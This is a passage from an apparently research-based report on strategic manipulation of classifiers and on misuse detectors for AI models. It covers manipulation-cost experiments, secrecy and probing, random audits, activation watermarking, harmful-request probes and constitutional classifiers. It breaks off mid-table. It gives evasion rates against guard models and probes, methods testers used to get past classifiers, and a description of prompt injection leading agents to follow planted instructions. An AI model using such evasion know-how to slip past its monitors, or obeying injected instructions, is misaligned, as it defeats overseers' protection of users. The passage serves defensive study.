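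Suppose senders can manipulate the first of two signals but not the second. Trustworthiness again has a variance of 1, and each signal equals trustworthiness plus an independent random error with a variance of 1. If m is 5, senders shift the first signal by 5βγ, where β is the weight on that signal and γ is gaming ability, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to trustworthiness.

| Rule | Weight on the manipulable signal | Weight on the other signal | Loss |
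|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore manipulation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Drop the manipulable signal | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed-point rule | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best committed rule | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The two signals are equally informative before anyone responds. Dropping the manipulable one is better than trusting it as much as the other, but halving its weight is better still. The signal that nobody can manipulate gets more weight than before, to compensate for the reduced weight on the other. Frankel and Kartik give a similar example from credit scoring. If borrowers find it harder to change the length of their credit history than the share of their credit limit they are using, a score should rely more on the history than the data alone would suggest.

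### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

To apply this, a designer needs to know how much people will change each signal in response to a given reward. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Companies in Kenya lend money based on how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to manipulate the data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to their phone use.

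The app ran in the background for about 16 weeks and recorded metadata such as the times of calls and texts, which apps people used, and the phone's location and battery level. From these data, the researchers calculated over 1,000 measures of behaviour. Each week the app offered every participant a randomly chosen "challenge", and there were three kinds:

- Control challenges paid a fixed amount whatever people did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
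- Simple challenges paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. The researchers varied the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money for a behaviour instead.
- Complex challenges, in the last part of the study, paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner.

The simple challenges measured the cost of manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour by n units costs a person ½cn², where c depends on the behaviour and the person. A reward of β per unit then leads to a change of β/c, so comparing people who were offered different rewards reveals c. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, list the estimates for 64 behaviours, in US cents. They imply the following costs for a typical participant:

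| Behaviour | Estimated cost of 20 more in a week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | $0.07 |
| Texts received | $0.07 |
| Calls made | $0.96 |
| Calls received | $2.22 |
| Different people who text the participant | $12.08 |

Texts were cheap to manipulate and calls were more expensive, especially incoming calls, which depend on someone else. Patterns were harder to change than totals. For example, changing how much a person's texting varied from day to day cost far more than changing the number of texts. Some of the highest estimates are not realistic prices. Adding one second to the average length of a call is estimated to cost over $15,000 because participants hardly responded to the reward.

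Rewarding one behaviour could change another. When participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they seemed to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The researchers could not measure most of these side effects precisely and left them out of the final model.

People also differed in gaming ability, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. Those at the 90th percentile found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th. Once there was a reward, behaviours that were easy to change on average also varied more between people. This supports giving those behaviours less weight, since variation between people is what makes a signal less informative.

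### Building and testing the rules

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best predict a characteristic y, such as income, from people's normal behaviour x. Björkegren and colleagues' *strategy-robust* method instead predicts y from the behaviour it expects after people have responded. With one behaviour, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The term β/c is the predicted manipulation, and it changes with each weight the method tests. The method averages over many possible values of c for each person, because the designer will not know how good that person is at gaming the rule. A further penalty limits each rule to three behaviours so that participants could understand it.

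The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.54 cents, but reduced the weight on sent texts to 0.11 cents. It dropped texts received and subtracted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening. The method did not simply avoid signals that are easy to manipulate, since evening texts are also easy to manipulate.

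The researchers then used both rules to pay people. Some participants knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners, while others saw the exact formula and a calculator that showed what they would be paid. The table shows how far the payments for income typically were from what each person should have received (root mean squared error).

| Rule | Expected error without manipulation | Actual error, secret rule | Actual error, disclosed rule |
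|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.57 | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.58 | $3.53 | $3.48 |

The standard rule looked very slightly better on unmanipulated data, but the strategy-robust rule had 5% lower error when participants could see the formula. Across all the characteristics in the study, strategy-robust rules performed 12% better than standard ones when both were disclosed.

Disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 17% on average and that of the strategy-robust rules by 6%. Much of this difference came from characteristics other than income and intelligence. For those two alone, disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by only 3% and that of the strategy-robust rules by almost nothing. Another version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), gave the average losses as 23% and about 8%.

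The results are more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. The income comparison for disclosed rules used only 90 weekly observations for the standard rule and 74 for the strategy-robust one. The strategy-robust rule even had a lower error after disclosure than before it, which is possible in theory but may well be chance. Even before manipulation, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so manipulation could not reduce accuracy by much.

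The participants were ordinary people who could earn a few dollars and risked nothing by trying. They had no experience of beating the rule and no criminal purpose. A malicious user may have much more to gain, but may also lose an account or be identified. The experiment is good evidence that a designer can measure manipulation costs and use them to improve a rule, but its estimates of those costs are not evidence about people who misuse AI systems.

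### Drop, retrain or anticipate

Dropping manipulable signals is the simplest policy and needs the least information. It is close to the best when a signal is so easy to manipulate that its ideal weight is near zero. Björkegren and colleagues object that it treats each signal as either impossible or effortless to manipulate, when most are in between. They simulated this policy with the costs from the experiment and found that it made rules less manipulable but sometimes removed so many useful behaviours that accuracy fell. In extreme cases, it left no behaviour predictive enough to use.

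A provider that retrains after each shift doesn't need to estimate how hard it is for senders to manipulate the signal, because it waits for them to respond and then fits a new rule. In the worked case with one signal, a provider that starts with a weight of 1 and keeps retraining moves to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and settles at the fixed-point weight of 0.68. The weight of 0.61 is close to the best one, but the provider doesn't stay there because fitting a new rule to the data at that point gives 0.73.

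Björkegren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated retraining with the Kenyan data. After about four rounds, the retrained rules performed almost as well as the strategy-robust ones, but then got worse. The rules for income declined slightly, while the rules for intelligence ended up worse than before any retraining.

Retraining may also never settle on one rule. Björkegren and colleagues ran another simulation with three invented signals, of which the most informative was the easiest to manipulate. The rules alternated between two levels of performance, as the spam filters did in Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding test, and were still alternating after a thousand rounds.

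| Rule in the simulation | Squared error on the training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| After one retraining | 3.28 | 626 |
| After two retrainings | 0.27 | 4,332 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 9.16 | 1.94 |
| Strategy-robust rule with inaccurate costs | 6.89 | 10.83 |

The strategy-robust rule performs worst on the training data but best in use, so a provider that compared the rules only on past data would reject it. The simulation exaggerates the difference, since the researchers chose the signals to illustrate the problem and the simulated people responded exactly as the method assumed. Training on data from all earlier rounds together reduced the swings, but the rule took several rounds to settle and its final version was still worse than the strategy-robust one.

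Retraining also requires the provider to recognise its mistakes, which is hard in misuse detection. A lender eventually finds out which borrowers did not repay, but a provider may never learn that an account it classified as honest was malicious. The next round of training would then treat that account as an example of honest behaviour.

Anticipating the response avoids some of these mistakes, but the provider must first estimate manipulation costs. It cannot recruit a representative sample of malicious users and pay them to change their behaviour. It could pay testers, but they would have different skills and much less at stake. It could also use market prices. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2020 price list on which 1,000 fake Instagram likes cost $6 and 1,000 retweets on Twitter cost $25.

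Expert judgement is the cheapest option. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The correlation between the predicted and measured costs was only 0.30, and the predictions varied far too little between behaviours. They implied that making calls was about 1.4 times as costly to manipulate as sending texts, whereas the measured ratio was about 14. Even so, in simulations with disclosed rules, the income rule based on these predictions did much better than the standard income rule, and the intelligence rule did about as well as its standard counterpart. In the simulation with invented signals, using cost estimates that were double the true values and left out side effects still gave a far lower error than ignoring manipulation.

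Rough estimates of how hard each signal is to fake therefore seem good enough to start with, as they were in Hardt and colleagues' test on spam reviews, at least for signals that clearly differ in difficulty. The estimates will become outdated when a new tool makes a signal easier to fake, so a provider that anticipates manipulation still has to collect new data. Fitting new weights directly to those data would pull the rule back towards the fixed point. The provider can instead use the data to update its estimates of how hard the signals are to fake and how users would behave without the rule, and then recalculate the best committed weights. Björkegren and colleagues describe how to do this when a rule is already in use, by subtracting the predicted manipulation from the observed behaviour. Their method requires the provider to vary the weights at random, and so to accept some less accurate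 verdicts to learn how senders respond.

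## What secrecy, randomness and probing change

Some participants in Björkegren and colleagues' study saw the exact formula that set their payments. AI providers keep their detectors' settings secret, so a malicious user has to work out what a detector responds to. How well secrecy protects the provider depends on how much the user can find out anyway.

### Degrees of knowledge

| What the sender knows | What the sender can do with it |
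|---|---|
| The exact rule | Calculate the cheapest disguise |
| Which signals the detector uses | Change the right signals, but guess how far |
| A similar detector | Test disguises on the copy, which may differ from the real one |
| Past verdicts only | Infer parts of the rule from what passed and what did not |

Even limited knowledge of a classifier can help an attacker a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' spam tests, an attacker who knew which words the filter used could get past it almost every time with only an imitation of the filter to work from. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that the most widely used guard models (language models trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe) are free to download. An attacker can therefore test requests on a private copy without the provider seeing the tests.

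### What a verdict gives away

Every verdict a sender sees eliminates some of the rules the detector might be using. Suppose a sender knows their suspicion score but not the cut-off, which could be any of 1,024 equally likely values. Identifying the cut-off takes 10 bits, and a yes-or-no verdict gives at most 1 bit, so ten verdicts could be enough.

A ban or a demand for identification also reveals a verdict, though a ban that comes a week later does not show which request caused it. Users can also learn from other people's verdicts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* mentions a German project that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring algorithm. A provider can hide its verdicts by flagging users silently, but the harmful answer then reaches the user.

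Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how many verdicts a sender needs. The sender does not have to reconstruct the whole rule, only to find an unflagged input that costs little more than the cheapest one. Their main results are for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag any total above a threshold. The sender's cost is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. They proved two things:

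- If features can take any value, the sender can get as close as they like to the lowest possible cost, for example within 1%.
- If each feature is either present or absent and every change costs the same, the sender can find an input that costs at most twice the minimum.

In both cases, the number of verdicts needed grows polynomially with the number of features, rather than exponentially. The second result holds even though deciding whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible in general. A sender can therefore evade a detector without knowing every feature that can affect its verdict.

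The proofs assume that the sender starts with one flagged and one unflagged example, knows the list of features (though not which affect the verdict) and can submit any combination of feature values. They also assume that the rule never changes and gives consistent verdicts. An AI provider's users cannot do all of this. For instance, they cannot submit an account of any age they like. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when verdicts are noisy or the defender often retrains the classifier. They also showed that this kind of search is hard against some non-linear rules. If a rule passes only two particular inputs and the sender knows the one that suits them less, finding the other takes luck or an exponential number of attempts.

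Lowd and Meek tested the second result on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Over half the time, the simulated spammer found a disguise that needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst disguise needed 50% more. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and how many words the spammer considered. They expected that a spammer who knew the field could succeed with far fewer. Even so, a user who sent an AI provider thousands of variations on one request would be conspicuous.

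In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn to predict them. The attacker needs to know what family of classifiers the defender chose from. The attacker's learned copy is accurate only on average, so it may be wrong about the unusual inputs that matter most for evasion.

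### When hiding the rule backfires

Secrecy can make manipulation harder, as it did for the standard rules in Kenya, but Hardt and colleagues considered it unreliable because information leaks and outsiders can learn from verdicts. Secrecy can also mislead honest people who need to know the rule to get the verdict they deserve.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* measures this harm with the *price of opacity*, which is the error rate when senders respond to their own estimate of the rule minus the error rate when they respond to the published rule. The decision-maker uses the same rule in both cases, and that rule is designed for senders who know it. If the price is positive, publishing the rule would have produced fewer errors.

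A small misunderstanding about the cut-off can cause many errors. In the earlier example, the provider flags scores of 45 or more and expects honest users between 45 and 50 to lower theirs. Suppose these users think the cut-off is 47. Those already below 47 do nothing, the others lower their scores to just below 47, and all of them stay flagged. If they think it is 43, those at 48 or above decide that lowering their scores that far isn't worth it, and only they stay flagged.

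The paper proves that every sender whose verdict changes because of secrecy would pass under the published rule and fails under the hidden one. Secrecy must increase errors if the share of senders whose verdict it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. For example, suppose the published rule misclassifies 2% of senders and secrecy changes the verdict for 5%. At most 2% can be undeserving senders whom secrecy catches, so at least 3% are deserving senders whom it newly rejects.

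The researchers also simulated how applicants would respond to a hidden rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. Secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when applicants had seen few other decisions, and still added about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving applicants lost a loan they would have got under a published rule. One applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but most of her contacts had been refused, and the changes she made based on what she inferred from them led to her refusal. The simulation used Prosper's risk scores, not actual repayments, to decide who deserved a loan.

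The same theorem implies that secrecy helps many misuse detectors. If only malicious users respond to the detector, then everyone whose verdict changes when the rule is hidden is malicious, so hiding it can only reduce errors. Secrecy is riskier where honest users have to do something to get access, such as document a project. A provider can publish what it requires from them and keep secret how it checks for fakes.

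*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* considers a decision-maker who updates the rule after each sender. Senders see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Senders with long memories are slow to react to a new rule, so the decision-maker can keep making mistakes after changing it. In other cases, the multiplier depends on how many starting positions let a sender reach the same disguise.

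These worst-case results assume that the decision-maker does not randomise and learns the truth after every verdict, and that some available rule would classify everyone correctly. An AI provider may never learn whether an account was malicious, and its users do not normally see its old rules, so the multipliers do not estimate how much worse it would do by keeping its rules secret.

### Random verdicts

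If senders can learn any fixed rule, a provider might use a randomized rule, which can give different verdicts on the same input. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* gives an example in which half of all people deserve acceptance, and a single feature shows which half. Acceptance is worth 1, and an undeserving person loses 0.5 by copying the deserving feature. Any fixed rule therefore gives everyone the same verdict and is right half the time.

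The decision-maker could instead accept everyone with the deserving feature and a random half of the rest. Copying the feature would then raise an undeserving person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.5, which only equals the cost of copying, so nobody copies the feature. The rule correctly classifies all the deserving people and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%.

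But the decision-maker has to commit to the rule. Once everyone shows their true feature, the decision-maker could be more accurate by rejecting all the undeserving people, but those people would start copying again as soon as they noticed. The paper proves, for a broad class of costs, that any random rule that beats the best fixed one creates this temptation to switch. A provider would also have to let through half of the requests it believed to be malicious, which is hard to defend if those requests could cause serious harm.

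Adding noise to the signal can have a similar effect and is easier to commit to, because a decision-maker who never sees the exact signal cannot go back to using it. In one of the paper's examples, noise improved accuracy and made it equal for two groups that differed in how easily they could manipulate the signal. The paper's results all cover a single feature, so they may not apply to a detector with many.

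Randomness can also make a detector harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li consider a defender who chooses between two classifiers at random for each input. If the classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability p, even an attacker with unlimited data will mispredict a share

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

of the verdicts. With 20% disagreement and an even split, that is 10%.

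Choosing at random between two classifiers gives limited protection against a targeted attack, in which the attacker crafts an input to evade one of them. The attack succeeds whenever the defender uses that classifier. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, it also evades the other classifier 80% of the time, because the two agree on 80% of inputs. If the defender uses each classifier half the time, the attack therefore succeeds 90% of the time. An even split is still the best choice, because favouring either classifier would give the attacker a better target.

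Accurate classifiers make this worse because they tend to agree. If each of two classifiers is wrong on 2% of inputs, they can disagree on at most 4%, and a targeted attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. In experiments with Enron emails, randomising between two filters made them harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the defender trained the filters on more data. Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without selecting them carefully.

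### Random audits

Random checks can deter manipulation if senders lose something when caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a decision-maker who can audit a signal instead of dropping it or giving it less weight.

Suppose a provider offers extra capabilities to security testers, and an intruder values this access at $100. A fake application costs $20. If an audit exposes it, the intruder gets no access and loses another $300, perhaps because the provider closes other accounts the intruder has paid for. Getting caught therefore leaves the intruder $400 worse off than succeeding.

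| Share of applications audited | Expected loss from getting caught | Expected net gain from faking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $80 |
| 10% | $40 | $40 |
| 20% | $80 | $0 |
| 25% | $100 | −$20 |

Audits deter faking when

pΔ ≥ D

where p is the chance of detection and Δ now stands for the difference between success and getting caught. D is how much better off faking would leave the sender than their best honest alternative, if there were no audits. Here D is $80, so an audit rate of 20% is just enough. If audits exposed only half of the fakes, the provider would have to audit 40% of applications.

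The required audit rate rises with the value of access. If access were worth $10,000 to the intruder, the provider would have to audit about 97% of applications. An audit deters less if it happens after the intruder has used the access, because only the $300 is then at risk. In that case, no audit rate deters someone who values the access at more than $320.

Audits can also encourage honest improvement. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught lowers the applicant's payoff by 2. If the chance of detection is 5%, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. Raising the chance to 40% increases that expected cost to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

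Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing is not always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best audit rate for society is the lowest one that deters faking. Senders respond only to the chance of a penalty (p) multiplied by its size (Δ), so a 2% chance of losing $4,000 deters them as much as a 20% chance of losing $400. A company that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare audits with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent audits with milder ones.

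*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that designing an audit policy is much easier when everyone above a threshold gets the benefit than when only a fixed number of people can. Access to an AI model usually fits the easier case. An audit also needs something it can verify, such as whether a company employs the user, and it cannot directly verify what the user intends to do.

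### A monitor with a secret key

Aremu and colleagues propose activation watermarking, which monitors a model using a secret, random direction in its activation space. They generate the direction from a secret key, then fine-tune the model so that its activations point towards it during harmful answers and away from it during harmless ones. An ordinary activation probe instead looks for a pattern that already exists in the model's activations when it produces harmful text, so anyone with a similar model can train their own probe and find much the same pattern.

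The monitor measures how closely the activations align with the secret direction, averages this over the answer and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold. The key hides only the direction. In the tests, the attacker knew the method and the original model and could send the modified model unlimited requests, but could not see the monitor's verdicts. The attacker therefore built a copy with a different key and searched for requests that produced harmful answers that the copy did not flag.

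The table shows how many harmful answers escaped each monitor when its threshold flagged 1% of harmless ones. Both columns use the same automated search for requests. The search did not account for the monitor in the first column, and in the second it was also set up to evade a substitute for the monitor.

| Monitor | Evasion rate, search ignored the monitor | Evasion rate, search used a substitute |
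|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

The substitute helped the attacker against the ordinary probe but not the watermark. Requests that evaded one key also evaded another 24% to 59% of the time. Searching against four keys at once produced only 16 successful requests out of 1,000, and 6 of those also evaded a fifth.

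The 37% figure makes the watermark look better than it is, because a sensible attacker would use the simpler search, whose harmful answers evaded it 68% of the time. The watermark still misses most of those answers, but it does better than the other monitors, whose evasion rates range from 88% to 93%. Three other kinds of attack that ignored the monitor evaded the watermark 34% to 67% of the time.

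Running the monitor takes very little extra computation, and fine-tuning the main test model took about four hours on one graphics processor. The model's scores on seven standard tests changed by +0.1 to −2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in coding. All the models tested were small by commercial standards, and other AI models judged which answers were harmful. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can see the monitor's verdicts, which a provider would reveal by banning users soon after a flag.

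The main advantage of a key is that the provider can replace it if it leaks, by generating a new direction, fine-tuning the model again and setting a new threshold. A secret design is much harder to replace. If users learn that a detector relies on account age and the wording of requests, the provider has to find other signals or accept that these have become less informative. Cryptographers have followed this reasoning since the nineteenth century in Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

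Replacing the key does not fix weaknesses that all keys share. Aremu and colleagues believe that some harmful answers produce only a weak signal under any key, which would explain why some requests carry over from one key to another.

### Detecting the search

A sender who learns from a classifier's verdicts has to submit many related inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a detector that looks for this pattern across an account's queries instead of judging each query separately. It cannot detect probing that a sender does entirely on their own copy of a model.

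The paper measures the strength of this defence by how many accounts an attacker needs. Suppose a provider closes an account after 50 closely related requests. A search that took 9,000 requests, near the low end of Lowd and Meek's medians, would need 180 accounts. Those would cost $9,000 at $50 each but only $360 at $2 each. The effectiveness of detecting probes within single accounts therefore depends on how expensive the provider can keep accounts.

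*MalProtect* (2023) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) both note that using several accounts defeats such detectors. Attackers can also make their queries deliberately dissimilar, so MalProtect adds other signals, such as how unusual the queries are and which features they share. Honest queries can also be very similar, as with the 2026 paper's example of stills from a security camera. A programmer who repeatedly asks an AI model to correct the same code would produce a similar pattern.

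*Blacklight* (2020) rejects every query it identifies as part of an attack, whichever account sent it, so an attacker gains no advantage by opening new accounts. An honest user who triggers the detector by mistake has one query rejected instead of losing an account. The defense works only if the detector catches most of the attack queries, because the attacker can learn from those that get through.

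Comparing queries from all users creates a privacy problem. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reviews detectors meant to stop people from copying a model through repeated queries. None of them combined queries from different users, so an attacker could avoid them by using many accounts. But the paper warns that if a detector used a log shared across users, its response to one user's query could reveal that someone else had sent a similar one. A provider could reduce this risk by combining queries only from accounts it has other reasons to link.

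## Signals in requests, answers and actions

Knowing which features a detector responds to helps a user evade it only if they can change those features. A detector can use the wording of the request, the model's answer, the model's internal states and, if the model is an agent, the actions it takes. The user writes the request and can influence the rest only through it, but they can't change some features without losing the result they want.

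| Where the detector looks | What the sender can change cheaply | What must remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | Vocabulary, framing, stated purpose, order of the parts | Enough meaning for the model to work out what to do |
| Answer | Format and vocabulary, by asking the model for different ones | Information the sender can understand and use |
| Internal states | Nothing directly, but different wording produces different states | Whatever the model has to compute to give a useful answer |
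| Actions of an agent | Order of the steps, choice of tools, unrelated steps in between | The steps that cause the harm, such as sending stolen data |

The harmful steps in the last row come closest to a conserved feature, because a data thief needs the agent to send the data. But many kinds of misuse require only an answer, so a provider cannot monitor actions alone.

### Topic is not purpose

A request's wording usually reveals its topic, and a detector can easily mistake the topic for the purpose. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained activation probes to flag harmful requests that led an agent to fetch web pages. For comparison, they replaced both the harmful topic and the harmful task in the same requests with neutral ones. The probes separated the two groups almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on six models.

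The researchers then had GPT-4o write 296 harmless requests on the same harmful topics but with protective or educational goals, such as checking facts. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes flagged 91% to 100% of these requests. In the first test, topic and task had always changed together, so a probe could do well by learning the topic alone. Among requests on a dangerous topic, a flag from one of these probes has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1 (100% divided by 91%), which hardly changes the odds of misuse.

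Adding the new requests to the training data largely solved the problem. The retrained probes caught over 98% of the harmful tool calls at a false-positive rate of 5%. A simple classifier using only the request's text did about as well, so the wording was enough to distinguish the tasks. However, a model had written all the harmless requests to a fixed pattern, and nobody had tried to disguise the harmful ones. Malicious users can also claim an educational goal, so wording is weak evidence about who is malicious. It is still useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, as OpenAI's fast topic classifier does.

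Other probes make similar mistakes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe on one of a model's early layers that distinguished two collections of harmless text (AUC 0.87) better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (AUC 0.64). In the same study, a threshold that blocked 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A provider that measures false positives only on everyday traffic will therefore underestimate them for people such as toxicologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work sounds dangerous.

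Rewording can also push harmful requests below a detector's threshold with little effect on its AUC. Suppose harmful requests score 8, harmless ones score 3 and the threshold is 6. If a new framing lowers every score by 3 points, the detector flags nothing, but its AUC is still 1 because the harmful requests still rank above the harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) found this pattern in a monitor that reads internal states. Rewording reduced the monitor's AUC by at most 0.03, but when researchers added persuasive framing to harmful requests that it had flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% of them.

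### Reading the answer with the request

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed Anthropic's first *constitutional classifiers*, which are trained using a constitution, a written set of rules describing which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Language models use these rules to generate training examples of each kind. One classifier learns from the examples to check requests, and another learns to check answers while the model is still writing them. To cover a new kind of misuse, the provider can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real cases.

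The system used 23% more computation than the model alone, and reading requests and answers separately made it vulnerable. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text, or by having the model write its answer in disguised terms that only someone who had seen the request would understand.

These disguises made the model less useful to an attacker, sometimes much less. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. Guessing would give 25%. The difference between the two disguises suggests that an attacker who keeps searching could find one that reduces accuracy less.

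Anthropic's next version used a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Using questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the new one in 226,000. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, testers would have expected to find only about four weaknesses in the new system.

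The combined classifier also needed about 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. Screening all traffic with a smaller classifier first, along with other improvements, reduced the computation by a factor of 5.4. The final version uses an activation probe for the first step. In the second step, it combines a probe with a separate language model, because the two tend to detect different things. This version needs about a fortieth as much computation as the combined classifier.

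Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is stronger evidence than a test on a fixed set of requests, because the testers could adapt, but it does not prove that no such method exists. No tester in the main programme found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

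An answer is most useful for detecting misuse when few honest users need anything like it, as with detailed instructions for making a weapon. It is much less useful in cybersecurity, where engineers and intruders may need the same working attack.

### Probes on production traffic

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini deal with cybersecurity requests. A simple probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages these sums over the text.

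Averaging token scores fails on long inputs. If a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in 900,000 tokens of computer code, and each harmful token scores 9 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.001, which is too low to reveal the request. Taking the highest single score avoids this, but then any one of the 900,000 harmless tokens can cause a false positive. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose for further testing a probe that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

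The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the text and classifies it. All the test data differed in some way from the probes' training data.

| Type of error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives: harmless security requests | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
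| False positives: very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses: short harmful requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: harmful requests in very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: conversations that gradually become harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: harmful requests altered by published methods | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: harmful requests that another AI model disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

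The chosen probe missed 3% of the harmful requests in very long texts, although it was trained only on short texts. Another version, which relied on the highest single scores, missed none but flagged 44% of the very long harmless requests. Training an older type of probe directly on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model over the same text, so it is practical to probe every request. Sending only the cases the probe was uncertain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy.

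This arrangement can still miss a well-disguised request. Flash missed about half as many of the disguised requests as the probe did, but it receives a request only when the probe's score is inconclusive. If a disguise lowers that score far enough, the request passes without reaching Flash.

Users cannot write a model's internal states directly, but they can influence them through the text they submit. Kramár and colleagues' probes examine only the input, most of which the user controls. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a probe on one of a model's middle layers that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 produced by an adaptive attack. Keyed monitoring is intended to make the relevant pattern harder for attackers to find.

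A provider can sometimes get more information from a model's internal states by changing what the model reads just before the probe runs. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes for malicious inputs on datasets that the probes had not seen in training. On one Llama model, adding text that named the criterion raised the AUC from 0.898 to 0.936, and adding an uninformative choice between A and B raised it to 0.934. The two additions differed much more at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the probe caught about 28 percentage points more malicious inputs with the criterion named than with the uninformative choice, which made the probe worse than it was with no added text.

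### Judging content or judging actions

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare monitors on two kinds of misuse. In a *split-up task*, or decomposition attack, the user divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In a prompt injection, a web page, email or other outside source contains a malicious instruction, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

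The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts, including harmful and harmless versions of both kinds and cases in which the agent refuses. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, wrote the agents' messages and simulated the results of their new actions. In the injection cases, it continued recorded runs. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 used general language models with different instructions and three used guard models.

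Two of the configurations read the whole conversation so far but judge different things. The content monitor rates how malicious the tasks look when taken together. The action monitor rates only what the agent is doing now and uses the rest as context. A simpler action monitor sees only the agent's current message. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the AUCs were:

| Monitor | Split-up tasks | Injected instructions |
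|---|---|---|
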